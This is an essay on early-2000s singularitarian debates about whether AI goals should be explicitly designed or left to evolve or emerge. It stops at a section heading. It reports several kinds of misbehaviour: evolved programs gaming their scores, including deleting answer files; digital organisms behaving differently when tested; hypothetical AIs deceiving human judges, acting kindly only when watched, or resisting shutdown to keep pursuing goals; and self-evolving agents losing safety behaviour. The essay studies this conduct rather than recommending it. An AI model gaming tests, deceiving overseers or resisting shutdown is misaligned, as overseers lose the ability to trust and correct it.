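# The Early-2000s Singularitarian Case for Designed, Verifiable AI Goals over Evolved or Emergent Ones

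## The people, the mailing lists and the kind of AI they had in mind

Between about 2000 and 2006, a small group of programmers and futurists who called themselves singularitarians argued about where an artificial intelligence should get its goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, their leading writer, held that nobody could trust an AI to stay benign if its goals had come from simulated evolution or had formed as the system grew. He argued that people had to design the goals in a form that they could inspect and that the AI would keep when it rewrote its own program. He used the term Friendly AI for an AI that acts to benefit humans and continues to do so as it becomes more capable, and he called this property Friendliness. Other people who wanted to build thinking machines answered him, mostly by email. Some thought he exaggerated the danger or doubted that any human could design a mind this way. Others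 preferred to teach an AI its values, or wanted governments to regulate the builders.

They all had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to think across domains. They had no such system to experiment on, so they argued from biology, software engineering and occasionally a small simulation.

### From the Extropians list to the Singularity Institute

The Singularitarians took the word "singularity" from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who used it for the moment when technology produces minds greater than human ones. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) collects comments on the idea from thirteen invited writers, and an open debate followed on the Extropians mailing list in September 1998. *A double feature on the extropians* describes the people on that list as techno-optimist, transhumanist libertarians. Transhumanists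 want technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. Max More and Tom Bell had formed the list's parent body, the Extropy Institute, in 1990. Its board closed it in 2006, and Vita-More (2006) told the members in *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future*.

Yudkowsky, then nineteen, thought the Extropians talked too much and did too little, so in April 1999 he announced a restricted mailing list for people who wanted to act. *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gave the list's purpose as bringing about the Singularity "as fast as possible", and the charter barred philosophy, ethics and morality as topics, apart from brief mentions. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defined a singularitarian as someone who believes that creating a greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to that end. The definition did not mention safety, but by October 2000 Brian Atkins,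 a close ally, was explaining to the Extropians that when Yudkowsky spoke of the Singularity he meant "a friendly one".

Another mailing list, SL4, split off from the Extropians and became the main venue for the dispute. The name stands for "Shock Level 4", Yudkowsky's label for the most startling tier of future technology. One member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default was an important topic there, and that Yudkowsky argued for dangerous. The list had moderators, and an early notice, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, warned subscribers that advanced topics were preferred to rehashing the basics.

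The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) dates from July 2000, according to a note added to *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy document that the Institute's creation had made largely obsolete. Atkins was its director and Yudkowsky its research fellow. From the start, the Institute meant to build AI as well as warn people about it. When it announced its charitable status, in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, it gave its long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching the first AI to exceed human intelligence. So when its staff argued that other people's methods were unsafe, they were also defending a rival plan.

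### The disputants

Ben Goertzel was the best-funded builder among them. Goertzel (2001) recounts in *Webmind* that his company, Webmind Inc., worked on a general AI from 1997, employed 50 scientists and engineers on the project at its peak, and collapsed in March 2001 along with the market for technology start-ups. He and part of the team then designed a successor system, Novamente. Goertzel was a friendly opponent, and Yudkowsky's main book on the subject opens with praise from him. But in October 2000 he told SL4 that he was not very worried about an AI turning evil from its own motives, and that he worried more about evil humans using AI.

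Eugene Leitl, who posted from a university address in Munich, was more alarmed than Goertzel and more sceptical of the Institute. He thought that breeding was the most likely way to get a powerful AI and that the result would almost certainly be unfriendly. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to instill values by reinforcement learning (training by reward) and wanted governments to regulate whoever owned the largest machines. Richard Loosemore came to the lists from cognitive science in the middle of the decade. He argued that a mind is a complex system whose overall behavior nobody can deduce from its parts, and he looked for stability in many weak constraints acting together rather than one top-level goal.

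Shane Legg had worked for Goertzel at Webmind and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. He shared much of the worry about superintelligence. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reports that Legg ended a London talk with a scenario of that name. But Legg doubted the plan to solve safety first and build the AI afterwards.

### Seed AI and hard takeoff

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI, an AI built to understand and repeatedly improve its own design. In May 2000 he had announced *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a long document on how to make one. The AI examines its own program, finds a change that would make it a better programmer, makes the change, and then examines the new program with its improved ability. Each round makes the AI better at improving itself, whereas in ordinary engineering the engineers stay about as clever as they were.

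If the loop runs quickly, the AI goes through a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human-level to far greater intelligence. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), hereafter CFAI, the book that states his case in full, Yudkowsky put the time at "weeks or hours". He pointed out that an AI could add hardware to itself and that transistors switch far faster than neurons fire. He also expected such a mind to develop nanotechnology, the manufacture of things atom by atom, which could give it nearly absolute physical power. The first AI's goals therefore seemed decisive to him, because if its makers got them wrong, they would have no chance to shut it down and try again.

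CFAI gives two separate reasons for assuming a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky thought it the most likely course of events, and he thought it the right thing to design for even if it was unlikely. He compared this to designing a bridge for ten times the expected traffic, since a bridge built for tanks can also carry minivans, but the reverse isn't always true. By his rough estimate, an AI that runs a traffic system puts a few million lives at stake and a superintelligence puts billions at stake, so a 0.1% chance of the second should strictly count as much as certainty of the first. He didn't apply that ratio strictly, but he did give the superintelligence case more weight because of its stakes. He admitted a weakness in this method, that an engineer can always add cautious assumptions until the problem has no solution.

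Goertzel agreed about the loop but expected the climb to superhuman intelligence to take years rather than hours, with the AI still operating within a human economy. In October 2000 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he hoped either to change Goertzel's mind about the forecast or to get him to agree that it made sense to "overdesign" for the faster case. Leitl shared the fear of a sudden jump. In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, Leitl (2001) reasoned that hardware was improving much faster than human programmers could learn to exploit it, leaving a growing reserve of unused capacity, and that AI might therefore emerge explosively.

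### Goal systems and three ways to get one

A goal system is the part of an AI that represents what it wants and ranks its possible actions accordingly. CFAI starts with a thermostat, which turns on the cooling at 74 degrees and the heating at 72, and so steers a room towards 73. Unlike a thermostat, a mind holds an image of the world as it is and another of the world it wants. It predicts what each available action would lead to and takes the one that leads closest to the wanted state. In CFAI's simplest diagram, an action A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing it has 8.94, so the mind does A. Yudkowsky used "supergoal" for something an AI wants for itself and "subgoal" for something it wants only because it expects it to serve a supergoal. He felt that his correspondents kept missing this distinction, and in September 2000 he complained on the Extropians list that they were "just playing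 with words".

Much of the argument about how an AI would get such a system concerned evolutionary algorithms, which work in four steps. Suppose a firm wants a short delivery route through ten towns.

1. **Population.** The program starts with a hundred routes, each listing the towns in a random order.
2. **Variation.** It alters them at random, for instance by swapping two towns in a route.
3. **Scoring.** It measures every route by a fitness metric, the score that decides which candidates survive. Here the metric is total distance.
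4. **Copying.** It copies the twenty shortest routes five times each, throws the rest away and returns to the second step.

After enough rounds of selection, the surviving routes are short, though nobody planned them. To breed a mind, a researcher would replace the routes with programs or neural networks and reward intelligent behavior. Singularitarians called this directed evolution because a designer chooses the metric, though the designer does not write the goals the survivors end up with.

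Some people thought evolution was the obvious way to build AI. Hugo de Garis was building special hardware to evolve neural networks. J. R. Molloy, a regular on the Extropians list, suggested letting AIs compete and terminating any that showed unfriendly tendencies. Leitl derided this suggestion in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* (2000), arguing that a useful AI would spread and sooner or later reveal a hidden malignant tendency or mutate into a dangerous form. Yet in the same message he called evolutionary algorithms by far the simplest way to produce robust, open-ended intelligence. He saw only one other route, copying the development of the brain, and ruled out humans explicitly programming a superintelligence.

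The Institute chose explicit engineering. When Leitl asked its staff to reassess their project, Atkins (2000) replied in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* that they had "no plans at this point" to use evolutionary programming. CFAI's account of this engineering focuses mostly on what Yudkowsky called structure, a design that makes the AI want to learn what Friendliness is, rather than on a list of forbidden acts.

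Goertzel took a third route, which combined self-organization with teaching. His team wrote many specialized modules and expected higher-level behavior to emerge from their interaction. This emergence was supposed to make the whole system respond coherently to its goals. People would then teach a "Baby Webmind" about the world. Like Yudkowsky, he rejected evolving a mind from scratch, because no computer of the day could simulate a large enough primordial soup.

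In practice the approaches overlapped. Goertzel thought that de Garis's machine might serve as a component of Webmind, and the Institute planned to teach its seed AI as well as design it. Leitl doubted that anyone could keep evolution out of a machine that kept rewriting itself. "Darwin really really wants to come in through every back door," he wrote on 25 September 2000. If he was right, avoiding evolutionary algorithms would not be enough to stop such a machine from evolving.

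### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky had started from the opposite view, believing in the late 1990s that a superintelligence would find the right goals by itself. He debated this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in December 1998, in an exchange on the Extropians list that survives. Yudkowsky had argued that if something is objectively the moral thing to do, superhuman minds will be bound by the same reasoning. Bostrom replied that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and that he saw no threshold of intelligence beyond which wickedness becomes impossible.

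Yudkowsky changed his view gradually. In a message of 14 September 2000, he explained that two years earlier he had thought it was enough for an AI to have "interim" goals, which it would reach by reasoning even if its programmers gave it none. He now believed that programmers could supply default goals in case the AI found no objective "meaning of life". In the same message he decided to write a web page about Friendly AI, which grew over the following months into CFAI. *The Singularitarian Principles*, in a revision dated the day after he released the first draft of CFAI, still rates his older belief that "superintelligent meant super-ethical" as "probably true".

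Yudkowsky has since treated his early position as a plain mistake, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* and at more length in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). The second essay dates the real break to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 plans and saw what they would have done. He had noticed the problem of Friendly AI in 2001 but pressed ahead, still constructing arguments for tolerating the risk of a fundamental error. He now concluded that he should not proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe". The messages of 1998 and 2000 support the first part of this history, but the date and force of the later break rest on his own recollection six years afterwards. The later break affects how to read CFAI, because he wrote the book before he adopted the stricter rule.

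### The documents and the case

The dispute left a trail of dated texts.

- **September and October 2000.** Yudkowsky, Atkins, Leitl, Goertzel and others argue on the Extropians and SL4 lists about why an AI would want to be friendly.
- **18 April 2001.** Yudkowsky circulates a draft of CFAI for comment. His announcement gives the contents, including a heading that reads "Evolution is not safe". Version 1.0 follows on 15 June.
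- **2002.** Yudkowsky and Goertzel debate the Novamente design on SL4.
- **9 May 2003.** Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, attacks the Institute's recommendations for neglecting politics and for leaving words such as "good" and "valid" undefined. Goertzel suggests in the ensuing discussion that the speed of the singularity is a key point of difference.
- **May 2004.** Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, revises the part of the theory that says what a Friendly AI should aim at. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, finds it improved but still inattentive to politics.
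- **June 2006.** Yudkowsky circulates a draft paper on AI and global risk, and defends its criticism of Hibbard on several lists.

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), Goertzel complained that he had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear logical argument for the central claim. He said that anyone who wanted one had to construct it themselves.

The case, assembled from the texts of 2000 to 2006, runs as follows. (1) A seed AI may rise far above human intelligence too fast for anyone to correct it. (2) Its goals will then determine what it does, and intelligence alone will not make it care about humans. (3) Directed evolution preserves only what its fitness metric rewards, and nobody has a metric that captures Friendliness. (4) There is no particular reason to expect undesigned goals to favor humans. (5) Reward and teaching are reliable only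 with an AI whose structure already makes it want to learn what its teachers mean. (6) People can build a general intelligence by design rather than by evolution. (7) They can give it a Friendly goal system that survives self-modification and copying. (8) They can inspect that system well enough to know that it is Friendly and will stay so. (9) Therefore, builders should design the first such AI's goals explicitly and not start it until they have.

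Premises (1) to (5) are warnings, and (6) to (8) are claims that a safer way exists. Someone who accepts the warnings but doubts the safer way has an argument for waiting. Leitl, for example, agreed that evolved AIs would be unfriendly but did not believe that anyone could program a superintelligence by hand. On 28 September 2000 he proposed that nobody build AIs with evolutionary algorithms until there were mature "uploads", human minds running on computers.

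## Why selection was said to lose any goal it does not score

Leitl wanted a pause on evolved AIs because he expected them to turn out unfriendly. CFAI's section on directed evolution gives the fullest explanation of why they would. Yudkowsky wrote it a little grudgingly, since the Institute had no plans to use evolution and he saw no reason to defend the safety of projects that did. But the method was popular among academics, and he thought an evolutionary project might have ten times the funding and hardware of its nearest rival. That might let it build a powerful AI first, even with a method he considered inferior.

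### Blind changes and a narrow score

An engineer who alters a program has some idea of what the change will do, but a random mutation involves no prediction. As Yudkowsky put it, "if a future event has no immediate consequence, it doesn't exist." A mutation can therefore wreck a part of the mind that will matter later. Damaged copies score badly and leave few descendants only if the fitness metric measures that part. Otherwise they do as well as intact copies, and may do better, because a mind that has lost some machinery can run faster. Yudkowsky called such damage a "feature stomp" and expected it to show up in the scores as improved efficiency.

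Biologists have an equation that makes the point exact. Price published it in 1972, and Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it before building a new model:

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z)

Here z is the amount of a trait in a candidate, f is the candidate's fitness, f̄ is the population's average fitness, and z′ is the average amount of the trait among the candidate's offspring. The first term, a covariance, measures selection and is positive if candidates with more of the trait also score better. The second measures mutation, averaged over parents in proportion to their offspring. If the score is unrelated to the trait, the first term is zero and only mutation is left. Random changes break complicated machinery far more often than they repair it, so the average amount of the trait falls.

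A hypothetical example shows how much the outcome depends on the metric. Suppose that every AI in a population starts out Friendly, that 1% of the copies of Friendly AIs in each generation suffer a mutation that destroys their Friendliness, and that no later mutation restores it. If the metric doesn't register the mutation, so that damaged copies leave as many offspring as Friendly ones, about 37% of the population is still Friendly after 100 generations. If the damaged copies run faster and leave 5% more offspring, less than 2% is still Friendly. If a test detects the damage and halves the number of offspring that damaged copies leave, the Friendly share settles at about 98%.

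Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could write tests broad enough to do this for Friendliness. The right way to help people varies with the situation, and a test can include only so many situations. If a tournament never includes a famine, a mutation that ruins an AI's judgment about famines does not lower its score. He did not think any self-contained test could be as varied as the real world, and concluded that "blind evolution will always eventually erase context-sensitivity."

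### The chess tournament

Yudkowsky illustrated the argument with an imaginary tournament. Someone makes many copies of a basic AI, mutates them blindly, has them play chess, and breeds the next generation from the winners. He conceded that this might produce a superintelligence given enormous computing power, on the order of 10^25 operations per second.

Three entrants could play the same moves and get the same scores while having different supergoals. One wants only to win at chess. Another wants to reproduce and knows that it can do so only by winning. The third wants to help humanity and believes that winning does this. The second and third also have to reason from their supergoals to the need to win, which doesn't improve their play. A mutation that removed this reasoning and left only the desire to win would not make them lose any more games, and it may save a little time. Yudkowsky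 concluded that any starting set of supergoals would collapse into the simplest and most efficient one, "Win at chess." Even a desire to reproduce would disappear, although winners are rewarded with reproduction.

This put him at odds with people who assumed that any kind of evolution gives a mind urges to survive and breed. The evolved player would have an instinct to guard its pawns, because careless players lose pawns and then games, but not its own memory, because nothing in the tournament attacks an AI's memory. Animals fear injury because injured animals leave fewer young. On this view, survival instincts come from the particular hazards a population has faced, so a tournament without those hazards wouldn't produce them.

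That claim is only about instincts. An evolved chess player with no instinct for self-defense might still resist shutdown, because it could reason that it can't win any more games once it is switched off. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich treat this argument, called instrumental convergence, as separate from the evolutionary one.

The collapse into "Win at chess" is also hard to reconcile with humans, the only known case of evolved general intelligence. By the same logic, humans should want nothing except to spread their genes. In a 2007 essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky wrote that such people would never bother with sex that involved birth control, and that women past childbearing would babysit their grandchildren until they became a net burden and then kill themselves. He explained the difference partly by arguing that a mind able to pursue such a goal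 by reasoning about consequences is hard to build. Humans like the taste of food, whereas the imaginary people eat only because they have worked out that food helps them reproduce.

Chess is an easier case than human evolution, because winning is a simple idea and the AI in the example already has it. The human example suggests that Yudkowsky was making two claims, and that the first is stronger. The first claim, that selection loses goals that don't affect the score, is true. The second, that the score itself becomes the goal, doesn't follow, because selection may instead leave a mix of preferences that happened to go with high scores. This makes it harder to predict what an evolved AI would want, but it is no reason to expect the AI to care about humans.

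### Three kinds of evolution

Yudkowsky's verdict depended on what was evolving and who chose the test. He thought undirected evolution was unsafe and could not think of any way to make it acceptably safe. Nobody chooses a metric in this kind of evolution. Programs compete for memory and processor time, and those best at copying themselves take over the machine. The survival drives that were missing from the chess player could well appear in these programs, because survival is the test. Boudry and Friederich, who are generally sceptical of evolutionary arguments for AI danger, also accept that superintelligent AIs that had "gone feral" and were reproducing without human supervision could pose a grave danger.

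Kindness can evolve in such conditions, but only within narrow limits. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky describes a simulation in which all-altruist groups were twice as fit as all-egoist groups, and altruism reduced an individual's fitness by only 3%. Altruists and egoists coexisted when groups had 25 members, but the altruists died out when either the group size rose to 50 or the fitness loss rose to 6%.

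He thought directed evolution of whole minds, as in the chess tournament, "might be made to work" but would be substantially less safe than letting an AI modify itself. He expected it to be extremely unsafe if the builders did not have Friendliness in mind from the start. He was particularly worried about builders who believed that all altruism is selfishness in disguise, because they would find it much easier to evolve a purely selfish AI than a balanced one, especially if they thought a selfish AI was what they were supposed to build.

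A project could also evolve single components, such as a sorting routine, each against its own metric. The programmers could exempt the goal system from mutation or triple-check it. Since every other component would have a narrow job, a mutation that distorted the signals between a component and the goal system should show up as a failure at that component's job. Partly because this approach avoids the pressures that arise when whole organisms compete to survive, Yudkowsky called it "less unFriendly", though not Friendly.

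He then listed the precautions under which an evolutionary project "would probably work out okay":

- The starting AI already has a goal system that can recognize and correct its programmers' mistakes.
- Evolution works on components, and the goal system is off limits.
- The training scenarios tell Friendly AIs from unFriendly ones.
- The builders try to evolve Friendliness itself and don't try to reproduce human emotions such as the instinct to return favors.
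- Survival and reproduction depend entirely on performing tasks, with no real struggle to stay alive.
- Someone screens each new design as early as possible.
- The builders understand the problem of Friendly AI and take responsibility for it.

This is a bigger concession than the section's concluding title, "Evolution is Not Safe", suggests. But the first precaution assumes that somebody has already designed most of a Friendly AI. Evolution could then improve the AI's abilities, but the designers would have set the AI's goals.

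### What foresight adds

Yudkowsky's preferred alternative was self-enhancement, in which the AI rewrites its own program. Suppose the AI is considering a faster planning routine that skips checking whether a plan would hurt anyone. In a tournament, a mutant with this routine would do well unless one of the tests involved a possible injury. A self-enhancing AI could reject the change without such a test, because it could predict the effect.

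To do this, the AI would need a picture of itself that included the step, or it wouldn't notice the loss. It would also have to understand the step as a subgoal of a larger goal, so that it could reject a change that technically fulfilled the subgoal but defeated its purpose. An AI could apply the same foresight within a tournament by examining mutations before running them, which takes little computation compared with simulating an entire mind. All of this depends on good predictions, and an immature AI would make poor ones.

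By 2006 Yudkowsky's complaint had changed. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), he objected that evolutionary programming works partly by chance and does not preserve its target exactly. Its code does what the programmer asked, most of the time and in the circumstances tested, but "the code may also do something else on the side". This hardly matters when the code plans a delivery route, but a seed AI would rewrite itself repeatedly, and errors could build up. If each rewrite had an independent 99.9% chance of keeping the target intact, the AI would more likely than not have lost it after 700 rewrites.

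In 2001 he had been willing to accept a carefully run tournament with a wide margin for error. Exact preservation is a much harder standard, which fits the stricter rule he says he adopted in late 2002, and it excludes far more than evolution. He made a related complaint that users of neural networks can't read their workings. He feared that the field would spend decades perfecting powerful techniques and then have to redo the work before anyone could build a Friendly AI.

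### How much depends on the tests

Researchers who evolve programs have reported plenty of evidence that selection rewards the score rather than the purpose behind it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 of their stories. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, scored them by their average speed over ten seconds, and got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Another group used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program and tested whether its output was in order. The winning program returned an empty list, which passed the test. In a third project, one program deleted the files containing the correct answers, which gave it and all the other programs perfect scores.

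Lehman and colleagues picked these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the stories don't show how often such things happen. The programs were also very simple and had nothing like a supergoal to lose. In several cases, including the program repairs, the researchers closed the loophole and then got roughly what they wanted. But physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon patched their model once, got a second physically impossible answer and ended the collaboration. The successful fixes could give some comfort to Goertzel, who expected a slow climb to superintelligence, but not to Yudkowsky, because a hard takeoff would leave no time to see the mistake and rerun the experiment.

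One of the stories is relevant to whether broader tests would help. Charles Ofria wanted to stop the digital organisms he was studying from evolving faster replication. His system paused after every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when those inputs appeared.

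Ofria changed the test's inputs to match the variety of the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their replication only part of the time, at random, which gave them a fair chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Leitl had warned Molloy in 2000 that a useful AI might have a hidden malignant tendency. Ofria's organisms had nothing that could be called intelligence, but the more varied test still failed to expose all the ones that could replicate faster.

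Yudkowsky was more hopeful about testing than his line about blind evolution suggests. He added that "blind" and "eventually" don't belong together, because evolution has to be blind only while the AIs are too simple to examine their own mutations, and by the time "eventually" arrives they may be able to. He also thought that if the first AI had a detailed picture of Friendliness and the tests covered a decent range of situations, any simple mutation to that picture might fail at least one test. Nobody has tried this with the kind of AI he had in mind.

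The nearest modern evidence concerns AI agents built on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent work through software problems for three rounds and distill its experience into strategies. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% when given the strategies. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although the underlying model had not changed. In a separate experiment, two models trained themselves on coding tasks for 200 steps, and their scores on a safety test gradually fell.

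These agents did not mutate at random or compete to reproduce, so the results are little evidence for or against the mechanism Yudkowsky described. They support his broader point that a behavior can gradually weaken while a system improves at something else. They also show that intelligent self-improvement does not by itself protect a behavior. Yudkowsky's condition was that the AI should recognize the behavior as worth keeping, but here the improvement process was aimed at success on the tasks.

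### Compassion as the fitness metric

An obvious response to this argument is to score kindness. Molloy joked in September 2000 about replicating the AIs "that work hard at gaining your favor". Goertzel (2002) took the idea more seriously in an essay on the morality of AI. He saw no reason why evolution by natural selection must produce a self-centered value system. A human or a simple AGI could act as "mating-master", deciding who reproduced, and could explicitly reward compassionate behavior. He added that some subtle obstacle might prevent such a process from producing complex intelligence, and that the science of the day couldn't settle the matter. He was more interested in engineering an AGI than in evolving one.

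Animal breeding offers some support for Goertzel's position. In January 2004 Perry Metzger, another SL4 member, cited Russian experiments on domesticating wild animals as evidence that breeders can produce astounding changes in a dozen generations or fewer. Boudry and Friederich use domestication as their main comparison for AI, because breeders with foresight can select for docility and against aggression. Yudkowsky's chess argument also offers Goertzel some support. If kind behavior wins, an AI that simply likes to help has a shorter chain of reasoning than one that helps in order to reproduce, and mutation could remove the scheming.

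A mating-master can reward only the behavior it sees. In *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a farmer who breeds from the hens that lay the most eggs. The farmer may get the most dominant hens, which have pecked their way to the top at the expense of the others. According to a summary on the discussion site LessWrong, such breeding programs produce hens that peck each other to death unless they live in individual cages. Similarly, an AI that was compassionate only when observed would score as well as a sincere one, and could do something else the rest of the time.

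In Harris's model, AIs design their own successors and humans decide which ones get computing power. Each program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who judge it. Harris assumes that the two parts evolve independently, that fitness has an upper limit, and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy that will only ever copy itself. Average fitness then climbs towards the highest reachable value. Because the two parts are independent, their sum is highest only when both are, so the population becomes as capable and as deceptive as it can.

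The model assumes that selection favors deception, so it can't show that it would in practice. As a remedy, Harris suggests replacing human judgment with objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. This would remove the pressure to deceive human judges, although programs might still exploit flaws in the tests. It probably wouldn't help Goertzel, because nobody has an objective test of compassion. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalls persuading another would-be AGI builder, who had been very impressed with evolutionary algorithms, that he couldn't "just find the right fitness metric". Goertzel's suggestion remains possible, but it needs either a judge that AIs can't fool or a way to check what they do when the judge isn't watching.

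### "Not Friendly" and "harmful"

People who object to evolved AI can mean that nobody can guarantee it will be benign, or that it will probably do harm. Yudkowsky's claim about the chess tournament was stronger than the first objection and weaker than the second. He wrote that the resulting superintelligence "would probably not be Friendly. I don't know what it would be." He gave no figure for "probably", but his reasoning is clear enough. Friendliness as he understood it is complicated, and a chess tournament does nothing to preserve any part of it. He did not predict that the AI would be hostile, and he went on to argue that it wouldn't even have an animal's instinct to survive.

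Concluding that an AI would be harmful because it is "not Friendly" requires the other warnings in the case, that the AI might become too powerful for anyone to correct and that undesigned goals have no particular reason to favor humans. An AI that cares only about chess is dangerous if it can turn the world's resources to chess, but the argument about mutation and selection doesn't show that it could. Yudkowsky himself predicted that things would probably be fine for a project that took all of his precautions. He also described a situation in which running the blind tournament would make sense, where runaway nanomachines were already consuming the Earth and people had nothing left to hope for except "the chance of unplanned Friendliness".

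## Whether emergence can be relied on to produce good goals

Few people on the mailing lists wanted to create a mind through blind evolution. More hoped that good goals would form as the parts of a mind interacted, or as many minds dealt with one another. Yudkowsky had once shared a version of this hope. Others feared that an AI built to be Friendly would turn against humans once it became complex enough. Both groups called what they expected "emergence".

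### The blank check

In CFAI, Yudkowsky distinguished two definitions of emergence. The first is higher-level behavior that results from low-level rules of interaction, and the second is behavior that nobody designed. A programmer who writes a few rules for simulated birds so that they will flock gets emergence only in the first sense, because she planned the flock. If a typing error makes a payroll program double everyone's wages, the result is emergent only in the second sense, because it isn't higher-level behavior. Yudkowsky thought that people who discussed Friendliness usually meant the second kind.

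Yudkowsky admitted to "something of a prejudice" against the idea of emergence, having read too many stories in which any sufficiently complex system becomes self-aware. He complained that people used emergence as a blank check, taking a trait they had seen in humans, such as a hunger for power, and announcing that it would emerge in an AI whether or not anything in the AI's history would produce it. An AI that had not evolved as humans did would need some other cause for such a trait. A prediction that gives no cause can't be disproved, and an engineer can't guard against a failure that nobody has described. Yudkowsky granted that such a prediction might still be correct, but he wanted a specific scenario before he would worry about it.

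He was defending Friendly AI against people who predicted that it would go bad, but the same demand applies to people who predict that an undesigned AI will turn out well. In October 2000 Goertzel wrote that his intuition about the intelligent Internet was that "intelligence, creativity and passion will be served". In 2010 he suggested that enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe, which would discourage an AI from crushing other minds. Neither idea includes a mechanism, so neither is more useful to a builder than the stories about machines that become conscious and turn hostile.

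Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Futility of Emergence*, extended the complaint to the first sense of the word, high-level behavior that arises from many low-level elements. This describes everything larger than a quark, so the label doesn't distinguish one thing from another. He accepted the verb, as in the statement that chemistry emerges from the interactions of atoms, where physicists have a detailed theory of how. He objected to calling intelligence an emergent phenomenon without explaining further, because the claim doesn't let anyone make new predictions about any mind. He called emergence "the junk food of curiosity" and suggested deleting "emergent" from such sentences to see whether their meaning changed.

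Calling something emergent does convey some information. Someone who calls the order in a street market emergent is denying that anybody runs the market, and they could be wrong. But a visitor couldn't use that claim to predict the prices. Similarly, saying that an AI's goals will emerge means that nobody will choose them, but leaves open what they will be.

### Subgoals that many goals share

Yudkowsky did accept one way an AI could acquire goals nobody had given it. Some subgoals are convergent, meaning they help with many different supergoals. An AI whose goal is to cure malaria and an AI whose goal is to win at chess would both do better with more computing power, so both have a reason to get it. His main example was becoming more effective in general.

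He thought people misread this as a drive for self-preservation. On his account, a typical AI wants the future to contain a capable entity that shares its goals, and it has no special attachment to itself. A like-minded AI arriving from the star Aldebaran would do just as well. Staying alive is simply an easy way to ensure that such an entity exists.

Even the subgoal of survival has exceptions. An AI that wants to shut itself down won't try to survive. An AI whose only goal is a single task that nothing can undo has no reason to survive after finishing it. Yudkowsky guessed that such an AI would become inactive, keep pursuing a leftover subgoal or act at random.

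Among the convergent subgoals, he welcomed self-enhancement, curiosity and some working equivalent of a human sense of beauty. Programmers would not need to add these to the AI's goals, because a Friendly AI would find them useful for helping people. He wanted to avoid two others. One was preserving the AI's current supergoals exactly as they stood, since he hoped the AI would go on correcting its idea of Friendliness. The other was turning all the matter in the solar system, including human bodies, into computers. An AI might gain very little from this, but even a small gain would be reason enough to do it if the AI's goals took no account of what is already there.

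Yudkowsky nevertheless denied that convergent subgoals were "a killer problem for Friendly AI". An AI pursues a subgoal only for the sake of its supergoal, so it drops the subgoal when the two conflict. Suppose an AI whose supergoal is human welfare considers dismantling a town to build computers. The computers would let it do 10 units of good, but losing the town would do 1,000 units of harm, so the plan scores −990 and the AI rejects it. Most other AIs would seek the computers, but that doesn't change the score. He described convergence as an interesting fact about the range of possible minds that gives a subgoal no "magical powers" in any particular mind.

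The sum comes out right only because the supergoal counts the town. If the designers leave it out, the same plan scores +10. Yudkowsky made this point with an AI that someone asks to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved in 2001. The AI converts the solar system into computers to work on it and kills everyone. He saw two ways for this to happen:

- **The AI does not look far enough ahead.** It wants to help people but fails to notice what the conversion would do to them. He thought a simple rule could catch this, such as checking how many grams of matter a plan would affect and thinking harder about the big ones. He also expected smaller mistakes of the same kind to show up in the laboratory first.
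- **The programmers make the proof a supergoal.** They want the proof for the sake of people who would read it, but they hand over the goal without that context. Yudkowsky called this "sheer gibbering stupidity", though he noticed that people who worried about controlling AIs often proposed subtler versions of it.

Yudkowsky dealt similarly with the fear that a subgoal would harden into a habit. In his example, a programmer asks an AI the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks. When he asks at 7:13 one day, the AI, used to starting with "six", says 6:13. Yudkowsky chose an error no human would make so that his readers would stop picturing human vices. He argued that an AI that understood how such habits form would want to prevent them, because they interfere with its real goals. His argument again depended on the AI having the right supergoal and enough foresight to protect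 it.

His reassurance therefore applies only to an AI that is already Friendly. For any other AI, convergent subgoals make the outlook worse. They supply the specific scenario he had demanded from the pessimists. Even without hostility, an AI can harm people by seeking the materials they depend on. He said this was the main reason to make sure the first superintelligence was Friendly.

Cooperation is also a convergent goal for an AI that depends on people. If it needs them for electricity and repairs, it has a reason to treat them well, whatever its final goals are. But that reason lasts only while it needs them, and it might stop needing them soon after a hard takeoff.

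### Goertzel's compassionate Webminds

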